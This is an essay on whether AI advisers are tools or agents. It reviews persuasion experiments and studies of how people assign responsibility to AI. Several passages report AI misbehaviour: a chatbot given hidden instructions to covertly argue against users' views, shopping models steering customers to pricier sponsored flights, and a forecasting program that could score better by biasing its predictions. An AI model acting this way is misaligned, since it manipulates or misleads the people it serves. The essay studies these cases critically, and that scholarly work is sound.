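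The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would win out over tools, because waiting for human approval is slow and businesses would prefer systems that act. He argued that agents would be better even at purely intellectual work, because they can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. The spread of AI products that send messages and fill in forms fits his prediction about businesses.

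Under the causal definition, a treatment recommender that requests a missing kidney test because the result will improve its ranking is an agent with respect to its own information, but not necessarily with respect to whether the doctor operates. So even if good advisers need some agency, as Gwern argues, it doesn't follow that they need to aim at their users' decisions. Removing a system's power to act also isn't enough to make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since the simulated chatbot that encouraged smoking could only produce text.

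In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more detailed proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

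A system that only predicts can learn to influence people if its training rewards it for outcomes that its predictions affect. Suppose a hospital trains a program by scoring whether its forecasts come true, and doctors watch patients less closely when it forecasts a poor recovery. The program could score better by making pessimistic forecasts. To avoid this, developers have to both keep the program from acting and keep the effects of its forecasts out of the feedback that trains it.

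Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, did something similar on a small scale. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. One algorithm also estimated the risk. After a participant had made her own estimate, a second algorithm decided whether to show her the first algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen kept the two algorithms separate partly so that the first would learn only to be accurate, and not to sway people with biased estimates. They trained the second on earlier cases, labelled by whether the human or the risk algorithm had come closer to the truth.

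The system gave advice in 37% of cases. Its users averaged 0.781 on an accuracy score where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the estimate and 0.719 for people who never did. They accepted 73.5% of the advice they got, while people who always got advice accepted 30.5%. The labels recorded only who had been more accurate, not whether people accepted the advice, so they would not have taught the system to push its advice harder if people had begun to ignore it.

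### Seeking influence and having it

Language models can change people's minds when instructed to. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. They attribute the advantage to how quickly AI can supply information, since trained experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

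An AI adviser's instructions largely determine which way it influences people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory, and most of the models substantially shifted people's beliefs in either direction. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

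In all these experiments, people sat down for a conversation meant to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested for such effects in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

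Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everybody $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason the hidden persuasion had so little effect is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But the estimated effect on people who did get the arguments was still only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark in a conversation about something else isn't very persuasive. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

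A system can be instructed to seek an effect on people and largely fail to achieve it, so evidence that an adviser has such an aim doesn't show that anybody is in danger. Evidence that an adviser changes behaviour also doesn't show that it aims to. A collision warning, for example, gets drivers to brake but doesn't adapt to whether they do.

It isn't even clear that the hidden persuader was an agent with respect to people's opinions. Velez and colleagues gave it an instruction but didn't train it on whether opinions changed. When only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers themselves adapted, adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money. As with the thermostat, the system that adapted included the people behind the machine.

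Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and they warn that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive. If the company trained the model on whether users changed their minds, the model might learn on its own what the researchers had to work out, including which users to try to persuade.

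## Why not call it a tool?

Most people would call the chatbot that covertly argued against basic income a tool of its makers. On the tool view, every AI adviser is a tool, because people give it its purpose and it does nothing on its own behalf.

People who call AI a tool are often responding to claims like Yuval Noah Harari's. The historian said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this way of thinking mistaken but increasingly dominant. The several arguments for the tool view don't all lead to the same conclusion, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

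### Standing back from a goal

Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. The argument is weakest on forethought. A medical program that breaks a clinical goal into steps and requests a missing test before ranking the treatments is looking ahead, at least in the sense the task requires.

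Reflection on goals is a harder test. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), on whom Margaryan draws, argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that people can stand back from their inclinations and from social pressure and ask what they ought to do. An AI system, by contrast, pursues its goal without evaluating whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, a treatment recommender that ranks options by expected survival can't assess whether survival is the right aim for a ninety-year-old who mostly wants to go home. A chatbot can raise that question if the doctor describes the patient, so the contrast no longer holds for what chatbots write. It may still hold for what they do next, because raising a doubt about a goal usually doesn't change a chatbot's own priorities.

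Even if no AI adviser can reflect on its goals, it doesn't follow that AI advisers are tools. Dogs and babies can't reflect on their goals either, and they aren't tools.

Ober and Tasioulas also recommend that people develop and use AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help human beings flourish, and they oppose building machines with human powers of reason. They argue that if somebody did build such machines, it would be wrong to use them as tools. As a warning, they cite Aristotle's defence of slavery, which treated some human beings as mere intelligent instruments. So calling something a tool can both describe it and make the moral claim that we may use it as we please. If an AI adviser turned out to have wants that mattered morally, calling it a tool wouldn't make them matter less.

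### Whose goals are they?

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises her to seek help. The reason for erring in this direction lies in the designers' aim of getting people to seek help, not in the workings of the software. The program may set itself smaller goals, but these serve goals that people chose. If it wrongly concludes that the user has recovered and she falls ill again, Popa looks for responsibility among the designers and programmers, and perhaps the clinicians who thought the program suitable for her.

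This is a good argument that the program's purpose comes from people, but it doesn't show that the program does nothing on its own. Popa in fact allows AI systems a minimal kind of agency, as long as any explanation of that agency includes the human goals behind the systems.

A guide dog can be both a tool and an agent. Breeders and trainers gave the dog its purpose, and its owner uses it to find her way. But when it leads her around a hole in the pavement, the dog is acting. "Tool" and "agent" therefore exclude each other only if "tool" means "merely a tool". The dog is more than merely a tool because it also wants things for itself, such as its dinner. Nothing suggests that the collision warning wants anything for itself, and the evidence about the chatbot is mixed.

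### Agency as a gap in our knowledge

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave accepts that one can define agency so that AI has it, but asks why anyone would need to mention it when a human agent is also involved. For example, a painter might buy a robot that paints to order. The results often surprise her at first, but with practice she learns which instructions produce which results, until she handles the robot as she would a brush. Gallery visitors, who lack this knowledge, insist that the robot made the picture. The painter thinks she made it with a robot, and she blames her own handling if something in it is wrong.

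Holtgrave concludes that we tend to credit machines with agency when we lack practical knowledge of how to use them. If someone burns her hair by misusing a toaster, citing the toaster's agency doesn't explain what happened. People can also master a device without understanding its insides, as photographers do when they learn what their cameras can do without studying the physics.

There is a little evidence that understanding has this effect. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent improved people's understanding of it and made it seem less autonomous. That supports Holtgrave's account of why people talk about agency, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

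Knowing how to handle something doesn't stop it from being an agent. A shepherd who has worked with the same dog for ten years knows what it will do at each whistle, but the dog still acts. Holtgrave grants that a labourer on a building site may be both a tool and an agent, and directs the argument at candidates whose agency is weaker than a human's, but the dog is one of those candidates.

The argument also fits painting better than advice. The painter can compare the result with the picture she wants, but the woman with chest tightness asks the chatbot because she doesn't know what the answer should be. If the answer surprises her, she can't tell whether she asked badly, the chatbot made a mistake, or she has learned something. She could gain practical knowledge of the chatbot only by checking its answers some other way, such as by seeing a doctor.

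### Language models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to print, library catalogues, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing did. On this view, the woman asking about her chest is dealing indirectly with many people, including doctors who wrote textbooks, patients who described their symptoms online, and workers whose ratings shaped the chatbot's answers.

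The most useful comparison is with markets. A price condenses facts about production that no single buyer or seller knows. It often guides people's decisions well, even though a market has no mind, so good guidance can come from a system that isn't an agent. People have long talked about markets and states as if they were persons, and Farrell and colleagues think people are prone to the same error with chatbots, which they call the successors to fictional characters such as Peter Rabbit.

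It is harder to prove from this that chatbots aren't agents, because doctors are agents and their knowledge also comes mostly from other people. Farrell and colleagues answer that humans and other animals can perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and devise new goals, while large models simply generate text and images and have no conception of truth and falsity. This fairly describes the earliest stage of a model's training, but it fits less well with the evidence that language models represent the state of a game board internally, and with the further training that rewards them for correct answers.

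Farrell and colleagues give a reason to think of a chatbot as something like an institution, such as a market, which many people contribute to and nobody fully directs. Their argument doesn't quite support calling it a tool, because no one uses a market the way a carpenter uses a hammer.

### Three features that hammers lack

Critics of the tool view cite features that would make AI advisers unlike any ordinary tool. One way to test whether a feature sets them apart is to look for a tool that has it but that nobody would call an agent.

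Output can be both surprising and excellent without coming from an agent. Ober and Tasioulas mention the 37th move that AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that supposedly no human player would have made. But people also use calculators because they don't know the answer in advance, and they throw dice, which is Holtgrave's example, to get a result they can't control. A chess endgame table is a closer comparison to AlphaGo. It lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left, and although it is only a table, it contains wins that grandmasters had missed.

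Ordinary tools can also learn after their release. A phone's keyboard picks up its owner's vocabulary, and a spam filter adjusts to the messages she marks as junk. The advisers that seem most like agents also aren't the ones that learn the most. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, point out that the largest language models cost so much to train that developers update them infrequently. The models behind social media feeds and advertising are much cheaper to adjust and can change far more quickly. So a video recommender may learn more from its users after release than a chatbot that can hold a conversation.

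A system's learning does cause a problem for Holtgrave, because users' practical knowledge of a tool goes out of date when the tool changes. A doctor who has worked out when to distrust the treatment recommender may have to start again after an update. What the system learns also matters. The keyboard learns what its owner wants to type, while a video recommender can learn which videos keep her watching late at night. It is hard to think of an uncontroversial tool that learns how to change its user's behaviour.

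The third feature is that a chatbot addresses its user's reasoning. Books do this too. A first-aid manual gives reasons for calling an ambulance, and a printed chart can send the reader to a different box depending on whether the pain has spread to her arm. But an author wrote every reason in the manual, whereas no author had written the chatbot's answer when the woman objected that she had been lifting boxes. Farrell and colleagues could reply that many people had written something like it. Even so, no ordinary tool can respond to an objection that its makers didn't anticipate, so this feature sets the chatbot apart the most. It also means that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, can persuade its user to make a mistake.

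Checking one feature at a time can't settle whether advisory AI systems are agents, because agency might consist in a combination of abilities that simpler things have separately. The endgame table produces surprises, the keyboard learns and the manual gives reasons, but none of them does all three. Still, the comparisons show that Harari needs more than the fact that AI comes up with new ideas.

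### Whose tool is it?

Margaryan describes the tool view as putting the human "at the helm", with a person using AI to reach an outcome that her own goals determine. That fits a calculator, because the person pressing the keys is also the one who wants the sum. But a tool can serve the purposes of someone other than whoever is interacting with it. A fishing lure, for example, serves the angler's purposes, though the fish is the one that responds to it.

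On Holtgrave's account, which comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, a hammer is a tool because of its place among other useful things. Hammers are for driving in nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for making walls. Similarly, a video recommender funded by advertising ranks videos to keep people watching, and keeps them watching to sell advertisements. In this chain the viewer takes the place of the boards. But she also uses the recommender for her own purpose, such as finding something good to watch before bed. The same system serves both purposes, and they can conflict.

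The problem is older than computers. Farrell and Shalizi recount how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load. The grades helped all honest traders, but they helped the owners of the grain elevators more, because the owners could mix good grain with poor grain so that the blend only just qualified for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical. A ranking of treatments could likewise favour a hospital's budget without drawing attention.

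*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus as chatbots that show advertisements or have done so in trials. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT.

Commercial interests could bias the advice AI systems give. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 language models on booking flights when the platform's interests conflicted with the customer's. Fifteen of the models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. The test doesn't show how often companies create such conflicts.

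In the other study, Francesco Salvi, a doctoral student at Princeton, and colleagues ran an online experiment with human shoppers (The Register, 2026). When a chatbot made neutral recommendations alongside a row of products, the sales rate was 30.3%, lower than with ordinary search. With chatbots that tried to persuade, it was between 37.6% and 38.7%. The versions the researchers labelled "explicit" and "subtle" did about equally well. Salvi told The Register that people can scroll past a sponsored search result or install an ad blocker, because a traditional advertisement is separate from the content around it. In a chatbot's answer, the promotion can be part of the advice.

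A shopper may therefore get advice that serves someone else even if none of the information is false. ProMarket notes that consumer law has traditionally looked for false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, and so may miss advice that is biased in ways consumers can't easily detect. The chatbot could still be called a tool, but it would be the seller's or the platform's tool while the shopper treats it as her own.

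### Does the word "agent" hide the people responsible?

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues argue in *Moral agency without responsibility?* that we should call only human beings agents. One of their examples is a program Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the company eventually abandoned it. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm: the system itself, its users, the users' managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms.

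On Floridi and Sanders's account, such a program could be a moral agent. It would be "accountable", in the sense that people could modify or delete it, but not morally responsible, because it has no intentions. Fritz and colleagues object that people can switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, just as nobody calls an avalanche that kills someone a moral agent. They worry that the label excuses the responsible people too early, and they suggest describing the program's contribution with words such as "factor" or "cause".

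This is a reason to be careful with words whatever AI systems are like, so it can't show that they aren't agents. If a chatbot had beliefs and desires that caused its advice, it would be an agent on Davidson's account, even if companies found that convenient.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, start from much the same worry and reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that responsibility stays with people, and compare the case to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring. But they argue that if we rule out machine agency from the start, we won't notice when we hand our own agency over to machines. They say that a system becomes more agentic as:

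- its operators specify less about how it should reach a goal
- it affects the world more directly, without a human in between
- it acts more as if it were pursuing a measurable objective
- it plans further ahead

Their example is a review of research on some subject. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the subject, and the user no longer decides which papers matter.

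Advisory systems by definition affect the world indirectly, but they can still take over much of a person's decision-making. Suppose a patient with a tumour used to look up and weigh survival rates and side effects herself, and now asks a chatbot which treatment to choose. She still makes the final decision, but the chatbot has already determined which considerations count and how much.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reply to Chan and colleagues by denying that agency is a property a system can have more or less of. They think people ascribe agency to one another and to things in social situations, and that it is tied to who is accountable for what. They warn that companies could benefit from convincing the public that their models are agents, because blame could then shift from the company to the model. Their position differs from the tool view because it allows that people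 might come to treat some AI systems as agents, but defenders of the tool view can use the same warning. Bryson likewise describes AI as a corporate product that people often use to blur accountability.

Defenders of the tool view can also answer Chan and colleagues by describing the loss of control as a list of decisions the user used to make and who makes them now. In the sponsored flights case, those decisions are now made partly by the platform, and saying that the customer had ceded control "to the AI" would obscure this.

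That answer works less well for the short-video service whose bedtime reminders led to more late-night viewing. The viewers lost some control, but the managers didn't gain it, since they had wanted less late-night viewing. Even if we call the recommender a faulty tool, it differs from a car with a stuck accelerator because it adjusts to how people react. To find the fault, an engineer would have to ask what the recommender was still optimising and what it had learned about viewers, the kinds of question Chan and colleagues want people to ask.

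Engineers can ask those questions without using the word "agent". Experiments can test whether the word makes people blame companies less. Avoiding it may not be enough to keep blame on people, since Longin's participants called the warning system a tool and still gave it a share of the responsibility.

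## Do people treat AI advisers as tools or as responsible agents?

Researchers test indirectly whether people see an AI adviser as an agent by asking who was responsible for an outcome, such as a crash. Most people can answer that question, though few have a worked-out view on whether a collision warning is an agent. The test relies on the usual view that only agents can be morally responsible. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story, called a vignette, and rate how responsible each party was, including the machine.

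Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, contrast two predictions. If people see an AI adviser as a second agent, they should hold it partly responsible for what happens and hold the driver less responsible than if he had driven alone. If they see it as a mere tool, they should hold only the driver responsible, perhaps more than usual because he had better information.

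### A stop sign in the fog

The main study had 746 participants, and each read one version of the same story. Alex is driving a new car with an "expert-level" AI assistant that scans the surroundings by radar. He comes to a stop sign in thick fog. In some versions, the assistant warns him by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and he follows its advice and brakes. In the others, a wiring fault has disabled the assistant, Alex knows this, and he brakes on instinct. He hits a car that had priority in the versions read by 388 participants and avoids it in those read by the other 358. Participants then rated how far they agreed that Alex was responsible and that the assistant was responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

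In a follow-up study, 194 people read the version with the crash, but with a device that had no AI. Longin and colleagues preregistered both studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The table gives the change in the average rating when the assistant or device was working rather than out of action:

| Rating of | AI assistant, crash | AI assistant, no crash | Non-AI device, crash |
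|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | +47 | +137 | −14 |
| Driver | −28 | −43 | −17 |

When the AI was working, people held it more responsible and the driver less responsible. Ratings of blame, praise and causal influence followed the same pattern. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, although Longin and colleagues had thought a voice might make it seem more like another agent. Yet in every version, participants firmly agreed that the assistant was a tool. Longin and colleagues describe this as a strong dissonance between what people believe about AI assistants and how they judge them.

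After a crash, people on average still disagreed that the working AI assistant was responsible, though less firmly than when it was out of action. The changes alone don't show where on the scale the ratings ended up, but the other published differences allow a rough calculation. With the assistant out of action, the driver's average was 18 points lower after a crash than after a near miss, so it can't have been above 82 on a scale that ends at 100. The assistant scored 143 points lower than the driver, which puts it at −61 or below. Adding 47 points for the working assistant brings its rating to −14 at most.

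When Alex avoided the crash, the working assistant's average rating was 137 points above a rating that can't be lower than −100, so it must have been at least 37. It was also slightly higher than the driver's, though the main analysis found no reliable difference between them. People clearly gave the AI credit for a good result. Whether they blamed it at all for a bad one depends on whether weaker disagreement counts as blame.

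### Does the AI make the difference?

Longin and colleagues conclude from the follow-up study that people divide responsibility only when AI is involved. The evidence is good for the responsibility people assigned to the machine, since the AI's rating rose by 47 points and the non-AI device's fell by 14.

The driver's rating, however, also fell when the device had no AI. The main statistical model did not detect this drop of 17 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. The two analyses give nearly the same estimate of the drop and differ only in how much uncertainty they attach to it. The model assumes the ratings vary as much as yes-or-no answers, which is the most that ratings with a given average can vary. It therefore likely overstates the uncertainty, and the drop is probably real.

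The article contrasts an effect found in the first study with a null result in the second, but it reports no statistical test of the difference between them. An effect can be significant in one sample and not in another without the two differing reliably. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the change in the machine's rating differs between the studies by 61 points, give or take 17, which is far too much to be chance. The change in the driver's rating differs by 11 points, give or take 15, which could easily be chance. The studies therefore differ clearly only in how people rated the machine, and there is little evidence that AI advice excuses a driver more than a warning from an ordinary device does.

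The follow-up also left out the case where Alex avoids the crash, which had produced by far the largest effect. People might give a lot of credit to any device that saves a driver from a collision. It is also unclear what the comparison varied. The article describes the change both as removing the AI label and as replacing the assistant with a mechanical tool, and a reader may picture a mechanical tool as cruder, whatever its label.

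### The pilot experiments

Longin's eight pilot experiments give mixed support to the main study's results. In the first, 17 people rated a surgeon about 15 points less responsible, out of 100, when he had an AI adviser, but the difference was no longer significant in the full analysis, which included the outcome of the operation. In the second, 12 people rated blame and praise instead, and the adviser made no clear difference. In the next two, with 50 and 25 people, advice seemed to reduce how much people thought a surgeon or driver caused a good outcome, but it had no clear effect after a bad one.

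The largest pilot suggests the opposite. Longin gave 464 people a story about Marcus, who drives round a corner within the speed limit and kills a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. Some read that he had an ordinary car and swerved on instinct, while others read that he obeyed an AI assistant that told him to swerve, either by talking or by vibrating. In the fitted model, people blamed Marcus more when a talking assistant had advised him (about 68 out of 100) than when he had no AI (about 57), and they blamed the talking assistant itself less (about 39). The increase in Marcus's blame was smaller with the vibrating assistant and may have been due to chance.

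The tool view predicts that people will blame an advised driver more than an unadvised one, because a warning gives him a better chance of avoiding the accident. When a pilot study with 150 people showed hints of this pattern, Longin wrote that a significant result would mean people perceive the AI as a tool more than an agent. When the larger pilot study produced a significant result, he attributed it to an unbalanced design, because the people who read about the ordinary car had no AI to rate. He then replaced the ordinary car with one whose assistant had broken down.

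That change made the groups easier to compare, since everyone now read about an AI, but it may also have added blame for driving with a broken assistant. A driver who keeps going through fog knowing that his safety equipment has failed can seem more at fault than one who never had any. If so, this extra blame accounts for part of the 28-point drop in the main study. A broken device without AI would have the same effect, which would explain the 17-point drop in the follow-up.

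Longin tried out the new design on 50 people for the crash and 20 for the near miss, too few to support firm conclusions. The near-miss question, as printed in the dissertation, was also odd because participants rated whether Alex and the assistant were "responsible for the accident" when there had been no accident.

### Bail, money and chemotherapy

Unlike Longin's studies, other experiments compare AI advisers with human ones. In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, with 200 people each, about whether to release defendants on bail. The vignettes featured humans and AI systems as advisers or decision-makers, and participants rated eight kinds of responsibility separately. They assigned AI systems and humans similar levels of causal responsibility and blame, but they assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and the future.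 They also expected both to justify themselves. Whether people hold an AI adviser responsible therefore depends on which kind of responsibility researchers ask about.

There is less evidence about advice on moral questions than there appears to be. Longin and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues, *Blame It on the AI?*, among the evidence that people hold AI responsible when it gives moral guidance. But that article is a philosophical argument, and it concludes that artificial moral advisers can't be morally responsible.

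*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment with real money. Decision-makers read one piece of advice, or none, and then behaved selfishly or generously. The advice was written by people or by AI, and some of it encouraged selfishness and some generosity. Evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish the decision-makers, and they also rated how responsible the decision-makers and advisers were.

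Evaluators punished selfish people less if the advice had been selfish and more if it had been generous. They considered selfish people more responsible after following an AI's advice than after following a human's, which suggests that AI advice shifts less responsibility away from the person who follows it. Yet they punished both groups about equally, although Leib and colleagues had predicted lighter punishment when the selfish advice came from a human. The difference appeared when evaluators rated responsibility on a slider but not when they spent money to punish, so experiments that use only sliders, including Longin's, call for caution.

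Blame also depends on how much the adviser leaves to the other person. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI gives instructions and a human carries them out. In one version, the AI tells him to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, it tells him only to make money, and he decides to hack the accounts himself. Participants assigned more blame and causality to the human than to the AI in the second version, and more to the AI when the roles were reversed. This suggests that an adviser that leaves the choice to its user would get less blame than the user, whether or not the adviser is a machine.

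People may also hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tested the hypothesis that they do so after a bad outcome. Participants imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. One would expect the opposite effect if people saw the AI as a colleague to share the blame with, though a system that helps approve loans is more of a partner than an adviser.

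Medical experiments mostly test how people judge the doctor. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge doctors more favorably for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

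*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeats this experiment and extends it to German doctors and German laypeople. The patient has ovarian cancer, and the hospital uses the AI routinely. As the title indicates, following the advice can protect the doctor from liability, but that needn't mean that anyone sees the AI as an agent. A doctor who followed the dosage table in a standard textbook would also seem more careful than one who ignored it.

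### What patients and doctors say

Findings from interviews differ from those of the driving study. Patients and doctors talk about medical AI as a tool and keep responsibility with the doctor. One patient in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* said that "responsibility remains with the one who is holding the knife in his hands". Others worried that doctors would gradually come to rely on the system and stop checking things themselves. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, both groups wanted a doctor to remain responsible for decisions. The doctors added that they don't control how the systems work, and one wanted developers to share responsibility but didn't expect them to.

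*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 cardiologists and 20 heart patients in the Netherlands about ARGUS, a system that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease in people with chest complaints. It could one day help decide whether a patient needs a scan. Eight of the cardiologists and 12 of the patients saw it as a way to clarify or check the doctor's judgement. Many doubted that a low-risk result would reassure patients enough to skip the scan.

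The interviewees nonetheless thought that ARGUS could shift responsibility and trust in the clinic, and Drogt and colleagues list shared responsibility as an open question. The interviewees were people who might use the system in future but had not yet worked with it. The interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so attitudes may have changed since.

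The interviews and the driving study don't necessarily conflict. Patients who insist on having a doctor behind every decision are saying how medicine ought to work, while people who rate an AI after reading about a crash are judging one event. The same person could want doctors to carry the responsibility and still think, after a particular mistake, that the AI was partly at fault.

Doctors and the public also disagree about who is responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarizes earlier surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible, while doctors more often pointed to developers and institutions. Studies that ask participants to rate only a human and a machine can't detect this disagreement, because they leave out developers and institutions.

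### From ratings to agency

Longin concludes that AI advisers are more than tools because they share responsibility with their users. He reasons that people give the AI some responsibility and hold only agents responsible, so they must see the AI as having some agency. He takes this to support his philosophical conclusion that AI advisers have a status of their own.

Participants raised the AI's responsibility rating even though they called it a tool, which casts doubt on the premise that people hold only agents responsible. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have meant only causal responsibility, which a tool can have. Longin worried about this causal reading from the first pilot onwards, so he later asked about blame, praise and causation separately.

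In the main study, all these ratings rose and fell together. This may be because people's moral judgement shaped their causal judgement, or because they thought mainly about causes and let that guide their other ratings. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that judgements of responsibility can also reflect someone's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent an error. A warning system has an obvious opportunity to prevent a crash, so people could rate it as more blameworthy without thinking it has intentions.

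A purely causal reading has trouble explaining why the non-AI device, which also gave a warning, got no extra responsibility. Its defenders would have to say that people expect more of a system labelled "AI" and so think it contributes more, which is plausible for a story about an "expert-level" assistant with radar. The label may also remind people of the company that built and trained the system. Participants could rate only Alex and the assistant, so anyone who wanted to blame the company could express that only by rating the assistant as more responsible. Some people may also take "AI" to mean something with a mind. These explanations have very different consequences for agency, and the ratings can't be used to distinguish between them.

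A better experiment would describe two devices with the same abilities and call only one of them AI. It would also let participants blame the manufacturer, and include a version in which a human passenger gives the warning. If the AI's responsibility rating fell sharply once participants could blame the manufacturer, they had probably been blaming the AI in the manufacturer's place.

The lower rating for the driver isn't evidence of agency either. Suppose a walker follows a misprinted map into a bog. Her friends will blame her less than if she had wandered in without a map, but they won't think the map acted. Bad information can excuse the person who relied on it whether or not the source is an agent.

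The gap between credit and blame also doesn't show that AI advisers fall between tools and people, although Longin suggests it does when he says that they get praise but much less blame than their users. Human advisers, too, tend to get more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, as Longin and colleagues point out. Mauricio Palmeira and colleagues reported this in 2015 and called it the other-serving bias. If the same bias is at work here, the gap makes the AI look like an ordinary human adviser. Only a version of the experiment with a human adviser could show whether the two differ.

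The evidence is mixed across different kinds of AI adviser. Longin and colleagues mention research in which people saw chatbots as having no intentions and so didn't hold them responsible for their recommendations. The case for attributing beliefs to a chatbot is stronger than for a collision warning, so responsibility ratings probably don't track the features that make something an agent on Davidson's account.

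Even if people did see AI advisers as agents, they could be wrong. Ancient Athens had a court that tried objects that had killed someone, such as a stone or a piece of iron, and expelled them from the country if it found them guilty. A trial is a more serious way of holding something responsible than moving a slider on a rating scale, but it didn't make the objects agents.

### If agency is what people attribute

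The example of the stones assumes that people can be wrong about whether something is an agent. Some social scientists reject that assumption. Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of an individual system. They draw on work by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who ask how people distinguish agents from non-agents and when they start treating AI systems as agents. They describe this as a kind of social licence. On this view, being treated as an agent is all there is to being one, so the experiments don't provide indirect evidence about a hidden feature of the machine.

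Some statuses do depend on how people treat someone or something. Paper is money because people accept it as money, and a woman chairs a meeting because the others treat her as the chair. But a castaway who lights a fire on an empty island has acted, although nobody is there to treat her as an agent. A defender of this view could say that people would count her as an agent if they saw her, but they would do so because of what she is doing and why. These facts seem to matter more than what imagined observers would conclude.

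This view also gives no clear answer about AI advisers, because people's attributions conflict. Timaite and Castelle mention a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who had talked to a chatbot described it as an agent and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle consider such variation normal because they think agency can change with the observer and the situation. In Longin's study, however, the same person calls the assistant a tool and gives it a share of the credit. Whether that person treats it as an agent depends on whether we go by the word "tool" or the credit rating.

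How people behave toward AI systems might be a better guide than either. Longin and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted both humans and AI systems as partners in a cooperative task, but felt guilty only about exploiting the humans. If holding someone responsible is part of a relationship in which each side can wrong the other, these people didn't fully treat the AI as an agent, no matter how responsible they might have rated it after a crash.

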